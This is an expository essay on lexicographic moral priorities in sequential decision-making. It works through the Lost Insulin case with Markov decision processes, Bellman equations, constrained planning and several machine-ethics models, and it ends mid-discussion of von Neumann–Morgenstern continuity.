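# Lexicographic moral priorities in sequential decisions with a cost budget

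## The problem and the decision model behind it

A lexicographic moral priority ranks one moral demand strictly above another, so that no gain on the lower demand makes up for a loss on the higher. Philosophers have long argued over such rankings. Researchers in automated planning and in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral judgement into computer systems, have recently begun to write them into mathematical models. In these models, an agent makes a series of decisions without knowing for certain what each will bring about.

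The Lost Insulin case shows the difficulty. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without a fresh supply. His neighbour Carla, who is also diabetic, keeps some in her house. Should Hal go in and take it without permission?

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman devised the case in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). In the original version, which Christie (2006) retells in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, Hal first makes sure he leaves Carla enough for her daily dose. Coleman concluded that Hal acts justifiably but owes Carla compensation. In his view, the taking infringes her right, but Hal would violate it only if he failed to pay. Christie disagrees and holds that someone who destroys property to save a human life owes nothing for it.

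Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, brought the case into machine ethics and made it harder by supposing that Carla will later need the insulin herself, so Hal may endanger her life by taking it. If either of them can pay, a new supply can reach her in time, but if neither can, her life is under threat. They also report Christie's argument that Hal has no obligation to compensate Carla, even when he has the means. Christie reasons that necessity would justify Hal's taking the insulin even if he were penniless, since no one should die because of poverty.

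Suppose Hal ranks the duty not to steal strictly above saving lives, or the reverse. Suppose also that doing right by Carla costs money and his money is limited. How should an agent plan when one moral demand has strict priority over another and acting well has a cost?

### Ranking and weighing

Lexicographic order takes its name from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters agree. Similarly, it compares two options on the first-ranked objective and moves to the next only if they tie. If $J_1, \dots, J_K$ are the objectives in order of rank, with higher values better, then option $x$ beats option $y$ when $J_k(x) > J_k(y)$ for the smallest $k$ at which their values differ. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) uses the same definition for costs, where lower values are better.

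Weighing works differently. It sets a rate of exchange between the objectives and adds everything up. Take three options open to someone who has made a promise and could also help strangers:

| Option | Promises broken | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 50 |

If keeping promises comes strictly before helping, C loses because it breaks a promise and the others do not. A and B tie on promises, so B wins because it helps more people. C would still lose if it helped five million people. Someone who weighs promises against helping might instead count a broken promise as equal to ten people left without help. C then scores 40, B scores 5 and A scores 3, so C wins. If a broken promise counted as more than 45 people left without help, B would win, but it would still lose to an option that broke a promise and helped enough additional people. *Why AI Safety Requires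 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines one requirement as lexically prior to another if we must uphold it however many violations of the other result.

The lower objective affects the choice only when options tie for best on the higher one. Exact ties are common when the higher objective is a count of broken promises but rare when it is a probability or an average. Some planners therefore allow a small loss on the higher objective, called the slack, to improve results on the lower ones.

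Any ethical theory that contains an absolute prohibition uses strict priority. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, though other deontologists would let a looming catastrophe override such a constraint. In political philosophy, John Rawls's priority of liberty places the basic liberties ahead of economic and social benefits. Whitfield, in *The Priority of Liberty*, likens this to alphabetical order, in that one must satisfy the first principle before moving on to the second.

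### Hal's choice as a decision process

The table of promises leaves out two things that matter to Hal: he does not know what his actions will lead to, and he may get to choose more than once. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model has room for several steps but not for chance, since the actions of Hal and Carla together fix the next state. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, add the probabilities. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. In its finite-horizon form it has five parts:

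- a finite set $S$ of states in which the agent may find itself;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the value of that transition;
- a horizon $H$, the number of steps after which the problem ends.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition function depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent arrived there.

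For the Lost Insulin the horizon is two steps of an hour each, after which Hal's regular delivery arrives and the dilemma lapses. In the initial state $s_0$ Hal is alive and has no insulin. If he waits, he dies within the hour with probability 0.6; with probability 0.4 he survives, still in $s_0$, and faces the same choice again. If he takes Carla's insulin, four things may happen:

- Carla turns out not to need it and both live (probability 0.6);
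- the stolen insulin is not enough and Hal dies (0.15);
- Carla dies for want of it (0.15);
- both die (0.1).

Once any of these has happened, or Hal has died waiting, nothing further changes. Each death counts as −10 and everything else as 0. All of these figures are stipulated for the example and are not medical estimates. Kolker and colleagues also test their algorithm on a larger version of the case.

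A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here a function $\pi(s,t)$ from the state and the time to an action. It includes the time because $s_0$ looks the same in both hours. A stationary policy, which depends only on the state, could have Hal take the insulin at once or wait through both hours, but not wait for one hour and then take it. Including time allows three policies with different effects: take now; wait, then take; and wait twice. (If Hal takes the insulin in the first hour, he never returns to $s_0$, so what the policy prescribes there for the second hour makes no difference.) Kolker and colleagues leave out policies that pick actions at random, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

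A history is one possible run of states and actions under a policy. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions:

$$P(h) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} P(s_t, \pi(s_t,t), s_{t+1}).$$

If Hal waits twice, three histories are possible. He dies in the first hour with probability 0.6, survives the first hour but dies in the second with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or survives until the delivery with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expected value of a policy is the average total reward over its histories, weighted by their probabilities. When the rewards measure utility, this average is the policy's expected utility.

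For the three policies the sums run as follows. Taking the insulin now gives

$$0.6(0) + 0.15(-10) + 0.15(-10) + 0.1(-20) = -5,$$

the figure that Kolker and colleagues report. The other two values follow from the same probabilities. If Hal waits and then takes the insulin, he dies in the first hour with probability 0.6 and otherwise faces the gamble just described, worth −5:

$$0.6(-10) + 0.4(-5) = -8.$$

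If he waits twice, the result is

$$0.6(-10) + 0.24(-10) + 0.16(0) = -8.4.$$

| Policy | Hal dies | Carla dies | Hal steals | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take now | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −5 |
| Wait, then take | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | −8 |
| Wait twice | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |

An agent who cares only about the expected number of deaths will therefore take the insulin at once, because waiting leads to a much higher expected number. But this measure doesn't account for who bears the risk or for the theft itself. Compared with waiting, taking the insulin now lowers Hal's chance of dying from 0.84 to 0.25 but raises Carla's from zero to 0.25.

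### The Bellman equation

Adding up histories is easy with two steps and soon becomes impractical, because their number can multiply with every further step. The usual way round this is a recursion that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let $V^\pi(s,t)$ be the reward that an agent who follows policy $\pi$ can expect from time $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$, and let it be zero at the horizon. Then

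$$V^\pi(s,t) = \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s,t),s')\,\big[R(s,\pi(s,t),s') + V^\pi(s',t+1)\big].$$

The value of being in a state now is the average, over the states that may come next, of the immediate reward plus the value of being in the next state. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, one takes the best action at every state and time:

$$V^*(s,t) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + V^*(s',t+1)\big].$$

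This is the Bellman optimality equation, and we solve it backwards from the last hour. In the second hour, taking the insulin is worth −5 and waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6, so Hal should take it if he is still alive and without insulin, and $V^*(s_0,1) = -5$. In the first hour, taking it is again worth −5, while waiting is worth −6 + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. Hal should therefore take the insulin at once, and $V^*(s_0,0) = -5$. We never needed to calculate the value of waiting twice, because we had already ruled out waiting in the second hour.

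The shortcut works because total utility is a sum over steps, so the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. It is not guaranteed to work for moral judgements that do not add up in this way, such as those that depend on the whole course of events.

### More than one objective

Kolker and colleagues object to combining all moral concerns into one number. If an injury counts −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which they think does not match intuition. A multi-objective MDP keeps these concerns separate. Its reward is a vector, $\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^n$, with one component for each of $n$ objectives. The value of a policy is also a vector, computed component by component with the recursion above.

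Give Hal's problem a second component that records −1 whenever he steals. The values of the three policies, with utility written first and theft second, are then (−5, −1) for taking now, (−8, −0.4) for waiting and then taking, and (−8.4, 0) for waiting twice. Which of these is best no longer has an obvious answer. The weakest test that one can apply is Pareto dominance: a value vector $V$ dominates a vector $U$ if

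$$v_i \ge u_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad v_j > u_j \text{ for at least one } j.$$

A policy is Pareto-undominated if no other policy's vector dominates its own. All three of Hal's policies are undominated, since each reduction in theft also lowers expected utility.

One can stop at the set of undominated policies and leave the choice to a person. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses on this set to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. When the priorities are already clear, a ranking of them can determine the choice. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025), on route planning for several agents at once, gives the example of ranking safety above energy use where robots work alongside people. The winner of a lexicographic comparison is always undominated, because any policy that dominated it would also beat it in that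 comparison.

If the duty not to steal ranks first, Hal waits twice and accepts an 84 per cent chance of death, whereas he takes the insulin now if utility ranks first. Neither of these two possible rankings selects the middle policy of waiting an hour and then taking the insulin, and neither does any exchange rate between theft and utility. Taking the insulin now is best if a theft counts as a loss of less than 3.4 units of utility, and waiting twice is best if it counts as a larger loss.

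### Goals, costs and bounds

Many tasks have a purpose that is not itself moral. An autonomous vehicle has to reach its destination, for example, while it limits the risk to other road users. The stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is the form of MDP that suits such tasks. Instead of a fixed number of steps it has an initial state $s_0$ and a set of goal states, which the agent never leaves and in which nothing further costs anything. Every action $a$ in state $s$ has a cost $C(s,a)$, and the aim is to reach a goal at the least expected cost,

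$$V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} C(S_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,S_0 = s_0, \pi\Big],$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Because there is no horizon, an agent might wander for ever. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, therefore make the usual assumptions: at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state, and every policy that is not proper has infinite cost. An optimal proper policy then exists.

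If there are several kinds of cost, one can minimise one of them and put a ceiling on the rest. This is the constrained problem. With $p$ as the cost to minimise and $\hat{c}_i$ as the ceiling on cost $i$, it reads

$$\min_\pi V^\pi_p(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_i(s_0) \le \hat{c}_i \text{ for every } i \ne p.$$

A ceiling can lead to a choice that no ranking would produce. Let Hal minimise expected deaths and allow him at most 0.4 expected thefts. Taking now breaks the limit, and waiting twice leaves more deaths than necessary, so the best of his three policies is now the middle one. (A Hal who could randomise would do better still. If he took the insulin at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise waited twice, he would stay within the limit at an expected utility of −7.04 instead of −8, so the ban on random policies is not free.)

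Someone has to choose a ceiling, and may choose one that no policy can meet. None of Hal's policies brings the expected number of deaths below 0.5, so a ceiling of 0.4 would leave him with no permissible policy. In a lexicographic problem, the standard at each rank is instead the best value that some policy attains, and under the assumptions above a solution always exists. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over constrained problems.

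The budget in the question about Hal and Carla is a ceiling of this kind on the expected non-moral cost of a policy. It limits only the average, so the agent can spend more than the budget in a single history. Suppose Hal pays 100 in compensation when he takes the insulin. Waiting and then taking the insulin has an expected cost of 40 and fits a budget of 40, but Hal pays the full 100 in every history in which he takes it.

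## How moral theories are written into the model

So far Hal's theft has entered the calculation as a number. That suits someone who wants as few thefts as possible. It does not suit someone who thinks it wrong to adopt any plan that may end in theft, however small the chance. Kolker and colleagues designed a model in which both people can state their views in their own terms, the Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process (Multi-Moral MDP). It is a tuple

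$$\langle S, A, P, s_0, H, M, C, L \rangle.$$

The states, actions, transition function and horizon are those of an ordinary MDP, and $s_0$ is the initial state. Three new items replace the reward function:

- $C$, a finite set of moral considerations, each a source of morally relevant information such as people's welfare or a duty not to steal;
- $M$, a finite set of moral theories, which use the considerations to compare policies;
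- $L$, a ranking of the theories.

The model is neutral about which moral theories are correct. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system before it is deployed, such as its owners, regulators and the people it affects.

### The parts of a moral consideration

A moral consideration is itself a tuple, $c = \langle \mathcal{W}, J, Q, \preceq, \approx \rangle$, with five parts:

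- the type of worth $\mathcal{W}$, which is the set of values that moral worth can take, such as the real numbers or the pair "true" and "false";
- the judgement function $J(s,a,s')$, which gives the worth of a single transition;
- the aggregation function $Q$, which combines the worth of an action's possible results with their probabilities and with the worth of whatever comes afterwards;
- the preference relation $\preceq$, which orders the values in $\mathcal{W}$;
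- the consistency test $\approx$, which checks whether two values are close enough to treat as the same. (A planner that improves its estimates round by round needs such a test to know when to stop.)

Suppose an action can lead to $n$ different next states, the $i$-th with probability $p_i$. The judgement function assigns a worth $w'_i$ to the transition to that state. A worth function $W$, which the planner has already computed for the next time step, gives the baseline $w_i$, the worth of continuing from that state. $Q$ aggregates the probabilities and both sets of worths into one value for the action.

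For utility, $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of real numbers, $J$ gives −10 for each death, and aggregation is the familiar expectation:

$$Q^W(W',P) = \sum_{i} p_i\,(w'_i + w_i).$$

This is the sum in the Bellman equation. Higher numbers are better, and two numbers pass the consistency test if they differ by less than a small $\epsilon$. An ordinary reward function is therefore one kind of moral consideration, and Hal's expected utilities do not change.

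An absolute ban on stealing needs no numbers. Its type of worth has two values, "true" if the agent breaks the law and "false" if not, and "false" is better. The judgement function returns "true" for every transition in which Hal takes the insulin, even when both neighbours survive, and "false" for every transition in which he waits. The consistency test is plain equality. Aggregation replaces the sum with a logical "or":

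$$Q^W(W',P) = \bigvee_{i} \big[\, p_i > 0 \,\wedge\, (w'_i \vee w_i) \,\big].$$

In words, an action breaks the ban if it has any result with positive probability in which the agent steals, either at once or later. (The published formula attaches the condition $p_i > 0$ only to $w'_i$, so a later theft in a state that the agent cannot reach would also count. The version above follows the stated idea, that any probability of breaking the law is wrong. Hal's results are the same under both.)

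To evaluate a whole policy, one works backwards from the horizon, as before:

$$W^\pi[t](s) = Q^{W^\pi[t+1]}\big(s, \pi(s,t)\big).$$

At the horizon, every state gets a neutral value, which is 0 for utility and "false" for the ban. If Hal's policy is to wait for an hour and then steal, the worth of $s_0$ in the second hour is "true" because he steals then. He does nothing wrong in the first hour, but with probability 0.4 he will still be in $s_0$ an hour later and will steal. The policy as a whole therefore breaks the ban.

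| Policy | Expected utility | Expected thefts | Breaks the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take now | −5 | 1 | yes |
| Wait, then take | −8 | 0.4 | yes |
| Wait twice | −8.4 | 0 | no |

Waiting an hour before stealing lowers the expected number of thefts but makes no difference under the ban. When the model counts thefts, none of the three policies is Pareto-dominated. Under the ban, taking the insulin immediately dominates waiting an hour, since it has higher utility and is no worse legally.

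The type of worth can also change what a lexicographic ranking selects. Suppose Hal could not bring himself to wait through the second hour, leaving only the first two policies, and the duty not to steal ranked first. If the model counts expected thefts, he waits for an hour and then steals. If it uses the ban, the two policies tie, and he steals at once because that has higher utility. A yes-or-no consideration produces many ties, so lower-ranked considerations determine the choice more often.

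The same functions can also evaluate a single history if $Q$ is given only the state that actually comes next, with probability 1. In the history where Hal takes the insulin and both neighbours live, utility is 0 and Hal breaks the ban.

### Why worth has to be additive

To find the best worth that any policy can achieve on one consideration, the planner takes the best action at each state and time:

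$$W^*[t](s) = \max_{a \in A} Q^{W^*[t+1]}(s,a).$$

At each step it keeps the best continuation and throws the rest away. This is safe only if a better continuation can never make the whole course of events worse. Kolker and colleagues secure it with an assumption that they name additive moral worth. Let $(W'^+, P'^+)$ be immediate results that are better than $(W'^-, P'^-)$ whatever comes afterwards, and let $W^+$ be a continuation that is better than $W^-$ whatever came before. Then the better results followed by the better continuation must beat the worse results followed by the worse continuation:

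$$Q^{W^-}(W'^-,P'^-) \prec Q^{W^+}(W'^+,P'^+).$$

(In the published version the preference signs point one way in the premises and the other way in the conclusion, but the accompanying words make the intention clear.)

The word "additive" is a little misleading, because nothing has to be added. The ban on stealing fits the idea behind the assumption, because removing a later theft can never make a lawful policy unlawful. Work on learning agents often uses a narrower assumption. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, for example, defines each objective as an expected sum of numerical rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

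Some moral views do not fit the model, such as the view that harm should fall evenly on Hal and Carla. One might score each step by the harm to Hal minus the harm to Carla and prefer totals close to zero. If we look at the second hour alone, a continuation that harms nobody scores 0 and beats one that harms Carla by one unit, which scores −1. But if Hal has already suffered one unit of harm, the harmless continuation leaves the total at 1, while the other brings it to 0. The backward calculation would have discarded the continuation that is better on this view.

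Thresholds also cause problems. Someone who regards any risk of death up to 0.3 as acceptable, and all acceptable risks as equally good, would rank continuations with risks of 0.1 and 0.25 equally. But if the agent has already run a risk of 0.1, the overall risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 with the first and 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325 with the second, which exceeds the threshold. The planner may have discarded the first continuation, because the two tied when it compared them.

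The usual remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. If the state records how much harm each person has suffered so far, a theory of fair shares can be applied to the totals at the end. The state must also record whether Hal has taken Carla's insulin, since he owes her compensation only if he has. This makes the problem larger, because each fact recorded multiplies the number of states.

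Kolker and colleagues also mention a richer type of worth. Instead of a single expected value, a theory could carry all the information about states and their probabilities back to the start, although this would lead to exponential growth. Its evaluation could then depend on the whole distribution of outcomes rather than only the average. The assumption would still be needed, because the theory would have to rank distributions so that a better continuation always improves the whole.

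More fundamentally, the model assumes that moral worth can be combined with probabilities at all. Kolker and colleagues list this among its philosophical assumptions, and someone who judges actions by their motives might well reject it.

### What the ranking means

A moral theory in the model is a pair, $m = \langle C^m, \Psi_m \rangle$. $C^m$ is the subset of considerations that the theory uses, and $\Psi_m$ is a rule that determines when an argument for one policy defeats an argument for another.

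The ranking $L$ assigns each theory a rational number, and the lower number has priority. With utilitarianism at rank 0 and the ban on stealing at rank 1, for example, utility decides and Hal takes the insulin now. Only the order of the numbers matters, so ranks of 0 and 100 mean the same as ranks of 0 and 1, and the gap between them is not a weight. (A practical merit of rational numbers is that there is always room to insert another theory between two existing ones.)

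Two theories may also have the same rank, which makes the ranking weak. Kolker and colleagues take a shared rank to mean that the stakeholder either has no preference between the theories or is morally uncertain. Someone with no preference is content to follow either theory, whereas someone who is morally uncertain may think that one is right and the other badly wrong, without knowing which.

The ranking also cannot represent degrees of belief. Suppose a stakeholder is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in the ban. She can give them the same rank, which treats her as evenly divided, or she can rank utilitarianism first, which gives it absolute priority. Kolker and colleagues contrast their approach with a voting scheme by Ecoffet and Lehman, in which each theory has a credence between 0 and 1. That scheme can represent her confidence, but it expresses each theory's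 preferences only as utilities.

A third possibility is that the stakeholder finds the theories incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If she were indifferent between taking the insulin now and waiting twice, the slightest improvement to one option would make her prefer it, but it might not if she found them incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that one can combine lexicographic orders with incomplete preferences of this sort, but $L$ has no separate notation for them.

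When Hal's policies share a rank, whatever the reason, the ranking alone cannot determine which one he should follow, so the model needs a further procedure to choose between them.

### Values that actions promote or demote

In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) build their model from values such as prudence, honesty and greed instead of whole moral theories. Each agent has an ethical context that labels every value as positive, negative or neutral, so obedience, for example, may be positive for one agent and negative for another. Each transition promotes a given value (1), demotes it (−1) or has no bearing on it (0).

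This gives four things to count. An agent that promotes a positive value causes good, and one that promotes a negative value causes harm. Demoting a positive value undoes good, while demoting a negative value repairs harm. Stojanovski and colleagues do not add the four counts together. They put avoiding harm strictly before doing good, so that the agent will not do harm as a means to a greater good. Among all policies, the agent first selects those that minimise

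$$V^\pi_{\text{harm caused}} - V^\pi_{\text{harm repaired}} + \epsilon\, V^\pi_{\text{harm repaired}}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1.$$

From the remaining policies, it selects those that do the most good, with a similar correction for good they undo. Their own example compares three policies, named by colour. The last column applies the formula.

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
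|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 + ε |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Blue ranks first because it has the lowest harm score, and red ranks last even though it does the most good. Without the $\epsilon$ term, blue and green would both score 1, and an agent that did harm and then made up for it would rank equal to one that never did that harm.

The order between harm and good is strict, but the model weighs harms against one another. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, ten harms that the agent causes and later repairs count the same as one that it leaves unrepaired. The model also counts all negative values equally. Stojanovski and colleagues leave a hierarchy among values to future work.

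In Hal's case, the recommended action depends on how the harms are counted. Let his death, Carla's death and the theft be three negative values. The two deaths need separate values because a transition can promote a value only once, so a single value for loss of life would count both deaths as one harm. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected harm of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 for taking the insulin now, 1.2 for waiting and then taking it, and 0.84 for waiting twice. Hal should therefore wait twice, but only because the theft counts as much as a death. Without the theft, the scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.84, and he should take the insulin at once. Whoever marks the transitions must also decide whether Hal causes his own death by waiting or merely allows it, and a different answer would change the scores again.

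The model is flexible in another respect. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, a longer French account, had already used it to express three kinds of ethics:

- Under divine command theory, some states are forbidden. Entering one promotes a negative value, and leaving it demotes that value.
- Under prima facie duties, certain states require certain actions. Neglecting a duty causes harm, and nothing the agent does later can repair it.
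- Under virtue ethics, the agent should follow the example of a morally good person. If it chooses the right action but chance takes it elsewhere, it only undoes good. If it deliberately chooses a different action, it causes harm as well.

The model's version of virtue ethics includes something like intention, because the moral worth of a transition depends on both what the agent was trying to do and where it ended up.

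They tested all three on a simulated self-driving car that makes three trips through a town. Reaching the destination efficiently ranks below avoiding harm and doing good. They measured the "price of morality", the percentage of value on the driving task that the car loses compared with a car that has no ethics. On the first trip, the car lost 25.82 per cent when high speed was forbidden. It lost nothing when normal and high speed were forbidden where there were many pedestrians, because the best route for a car without ethics already complied. With both rules together, it lost 36.12 per cent, probably because the ban on high speed changed the best route to one where the pedestrian rule made a difference. The exact percentages mean little outside the experiment, as Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge, because they depend on how one designs the reward for the driving task. But they show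 that one cannot work out the loss from a set of moral rules by measuring the loss from each rule separately.

### Ranked statements about whole plans

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem of additivity by judging complete courses of events. They write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". One of their examples is the rule that in cold weather one should close external doors immediately after opening them. Whether leaving a door open now is a fault depends on what the agent did a moment ago, and a temporal formula can express this dependence directly.

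The agent's values come in ranked sets $\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_m$, with the most important first. Let $\mathrm{Sat}(\Omega_k, \pi)$ be the set of values of rank $k$ that plan $\pi$ satisfies. Plan $\pi_2$ beats plan $\pi_1$ if there is a rank $k$ at which

$$\mathrm{Sat}(\Omega_k, \pi_1) \subset \mathrm{Sat}(\Omega_k, \pi_2)$$

and the two plans satisfy exactly the same values at every more important rank. In other words, at the first rank where they differ, the better plan satisfies everything that the other does and something more. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts the satisfied values at each rank instead.

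The two versions treat values of equal rank differently. Suppose that "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" share a rank and the agent can satisfy only one of them. Under the first version the two plans are incomparable, and under the second they tie. Either way, the agent has no reason to prefer the plan in which nobody dies. Grandi and colleagues use this case to argue that values need ranks.

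The main example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its desires are to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

Grandi and colleagues use a number, the robot's degree of morality, to set where its desires rank relative to its values. At degree 3 the desires come last, so the robot asks politely and arrives late. Degree 2 might suit an urgent delivery to a patient in surgery. The desires then come before the value of not annoying people, so the robot sounds its horn when it is away from the theatre. Near the theatre it never sounds the horn at either degree, because safety still comes first. At degree 1 the desires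 would override safety too, so Grandi and colleagues recommend ruling out that setting for this robot.

Comparing two given plans is quick, taking time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding out whether any plan beats a given one is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Classical planning without moral values is already this hard, so in the worst case the values add little difficulty. The ranking also makes choices easy to explain, because whenever one plan beats another, the result can be traced to a particular value or set of values.

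The main limitation for a case like Hal's is that every action must have a known result, so stating his problem in this form would require knowing in advance whether Carla will need her insulin. A later paper by Grandi, Lorini and Parker allows for uncertainty about what other agents will do, but Kolker and colleagues note that it does so without probabilities. Grandi and colleagues also point out that their language is less suited to values that can be satisfied to different degrees. Expected utility is such a value. The Multi-Moral MDP can handle expected utility alongside an absolute ban, but as the example of fair shares showed, it may need more states to deal with judgements about the past.

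### Is a moral theory more than a signal?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object more generally to this way of representing morality. They assess reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from a reward signal, by the standards of metanormative theory. This branch of philosophy studies what notions such as "right", "good" and "reason" mean and how they are related.

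Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. You ought to save the child. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though a weaker one, and it explains why you feel you should apologise afterwards. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a single reward cannot capture this, because it allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect and real decisions usually involve several. They also expect reasons to differ in kind, so that they cannot always be added up like numbers. Finally, rewards come in degrees, so they do not fit the judgment that an action is either right or wrong.

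Much of this does not apply to the Multi-Moral MDP, which Knoks and Slavkovik do not discuss. It keeps different considerations apart and, as the ban on stealing shows, does not require worth to be a number or come in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that separate rewards help. Of the three systems they examine, they find that the one by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each of several ranked values, fits best.

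They still have two complaints about that system. One is that it treats the agent's own goal as an ethical value and can even rank it above other ethical values. Kolker and colleagues avoid this by not attaching the non-moral cost in their model to any moral theory.

The other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation. The child's life matters more than the dinner, but most philosophers think that in other circumstances a promise could matter more than someone's welfare. The ranking $L$ has the same defect because it does not vary from state to state. Giving the theories equal rank would not help, because they would then be equal in every state.

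The judgement function can take account of circumstances. A consideration about promises might count a broken promise as a violation only if no life was at stake, so that promises could rank above welfare without any child having to drown. But the model would then record no violation when someone broke a promise to save a life, so nothing in it would explain the apology. Likewise, if the ban on stealing made an exception for thefts that save a life, nothing in the model would explain the compensation that Coleman thought Hal would owe Carla. One can add a separate consideration for the debt, but then someone has to foresee every such remainder and write it in.

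A moral theory in this model consists of one or more considerations and a rule for comparing policies. A single theory could include both promises and welfare, and its rule could give more weight to one or the other depending on the situation. Both would remain in the record, including the one that was outweighed. This seems to answer, in principle, the objection that a theory is merely a signal. However, Kolker and colleagues implement only theories with a single consideration, so in practice each of their theories is still fairly close to a signal with a rank attached. Nobody has yet shown with this model that a sensible rule for several considerations can be written down, or that a planner could use one efficiently.

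Knoks and Slavkovik claim only that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better we can understand it in terms of these philosophical notions, so they do not regard their test as decisive. One attempt to represent reasons directly suggests that such an approach may have other weaknesses. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) derives its moral obligations from default rules, which link features of a situation to what the agent ought to do, and it learns its reasons from a moral judge's feedback. So far, it cannot consider expected outcomes in its moral decisions. That would be a serious problem for Hal, whose choice depends on how likely he and Carla are to die under each policy. One proposed remedy is to let the agent learn a policy with several objectives, if we are willing to let it fulfil a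 moral goal well enough instead of as well as possible.

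## Why a strict ranking is not a single reward

Kolker and colleagues keep moral theories separate and rank them. Much of reinforcement learning instead relies on the reward hypothesis, formulated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives step by step. If that is right, a strict ranking is only a roundabout way of giving the higher demand a very large weight. Whether a single reward can replace the ranking depends on whether it has to work for every gamble the agent might face or only for one known problem.

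### One infinitely bad outcome

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences among gambles. A lottery, in their sense, is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Write $p \succsim q$ if lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$, $p \succ q$ if it is better, and $p \approx q$ if the two are equally good. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four axioms as follows:

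- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- Independence: for any probability $\alpha < 1$, $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)q \succsim \alpha p + (1-\alpha)r$ exactly when $q \succsim r$.
- Continuity: if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, then some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 makes $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q$.

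Completeness rules out incomparable options. Independence applies to cases like a biased coin that gives you $p$ on heads and your choice of $q$ or $r$ on tails. Your choice matters only on tails, so what happens on heads should not affect it. Continuity means that for any lottery ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by expected utility, $u(p) = \sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$, for some utility function $u$. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

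Strict priority breaks the fourth axiom, continuity. The person who puts keeping promises before helping strangers prefers helping five people (B) to helping three (A), and prefers either to breaking a promise (C). Continuity requires some gamble between B and C to be exactly as good as A for her. But she prefers A if the gamble carries any chance of C, however small, and prefers the gamble if it carries none, so she is never indifferent between them.

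No choice of numbers gets round this. Let B be worth 5, A be worth 3 and C be worth $-L$. The gamble is then as good as A when the probability of C is $2/(5+L)$. If $L$ is a million, she accepts a risk of just under two in a million for the sake of two more people. Raising $L$ lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. Setting $L$ to infinity doesn't help either, because a 1 per cent risk of breaking the promise and a 50 per cent risk would then be equally bad. (Whether anyone should have such preferences is a separate dispute.)

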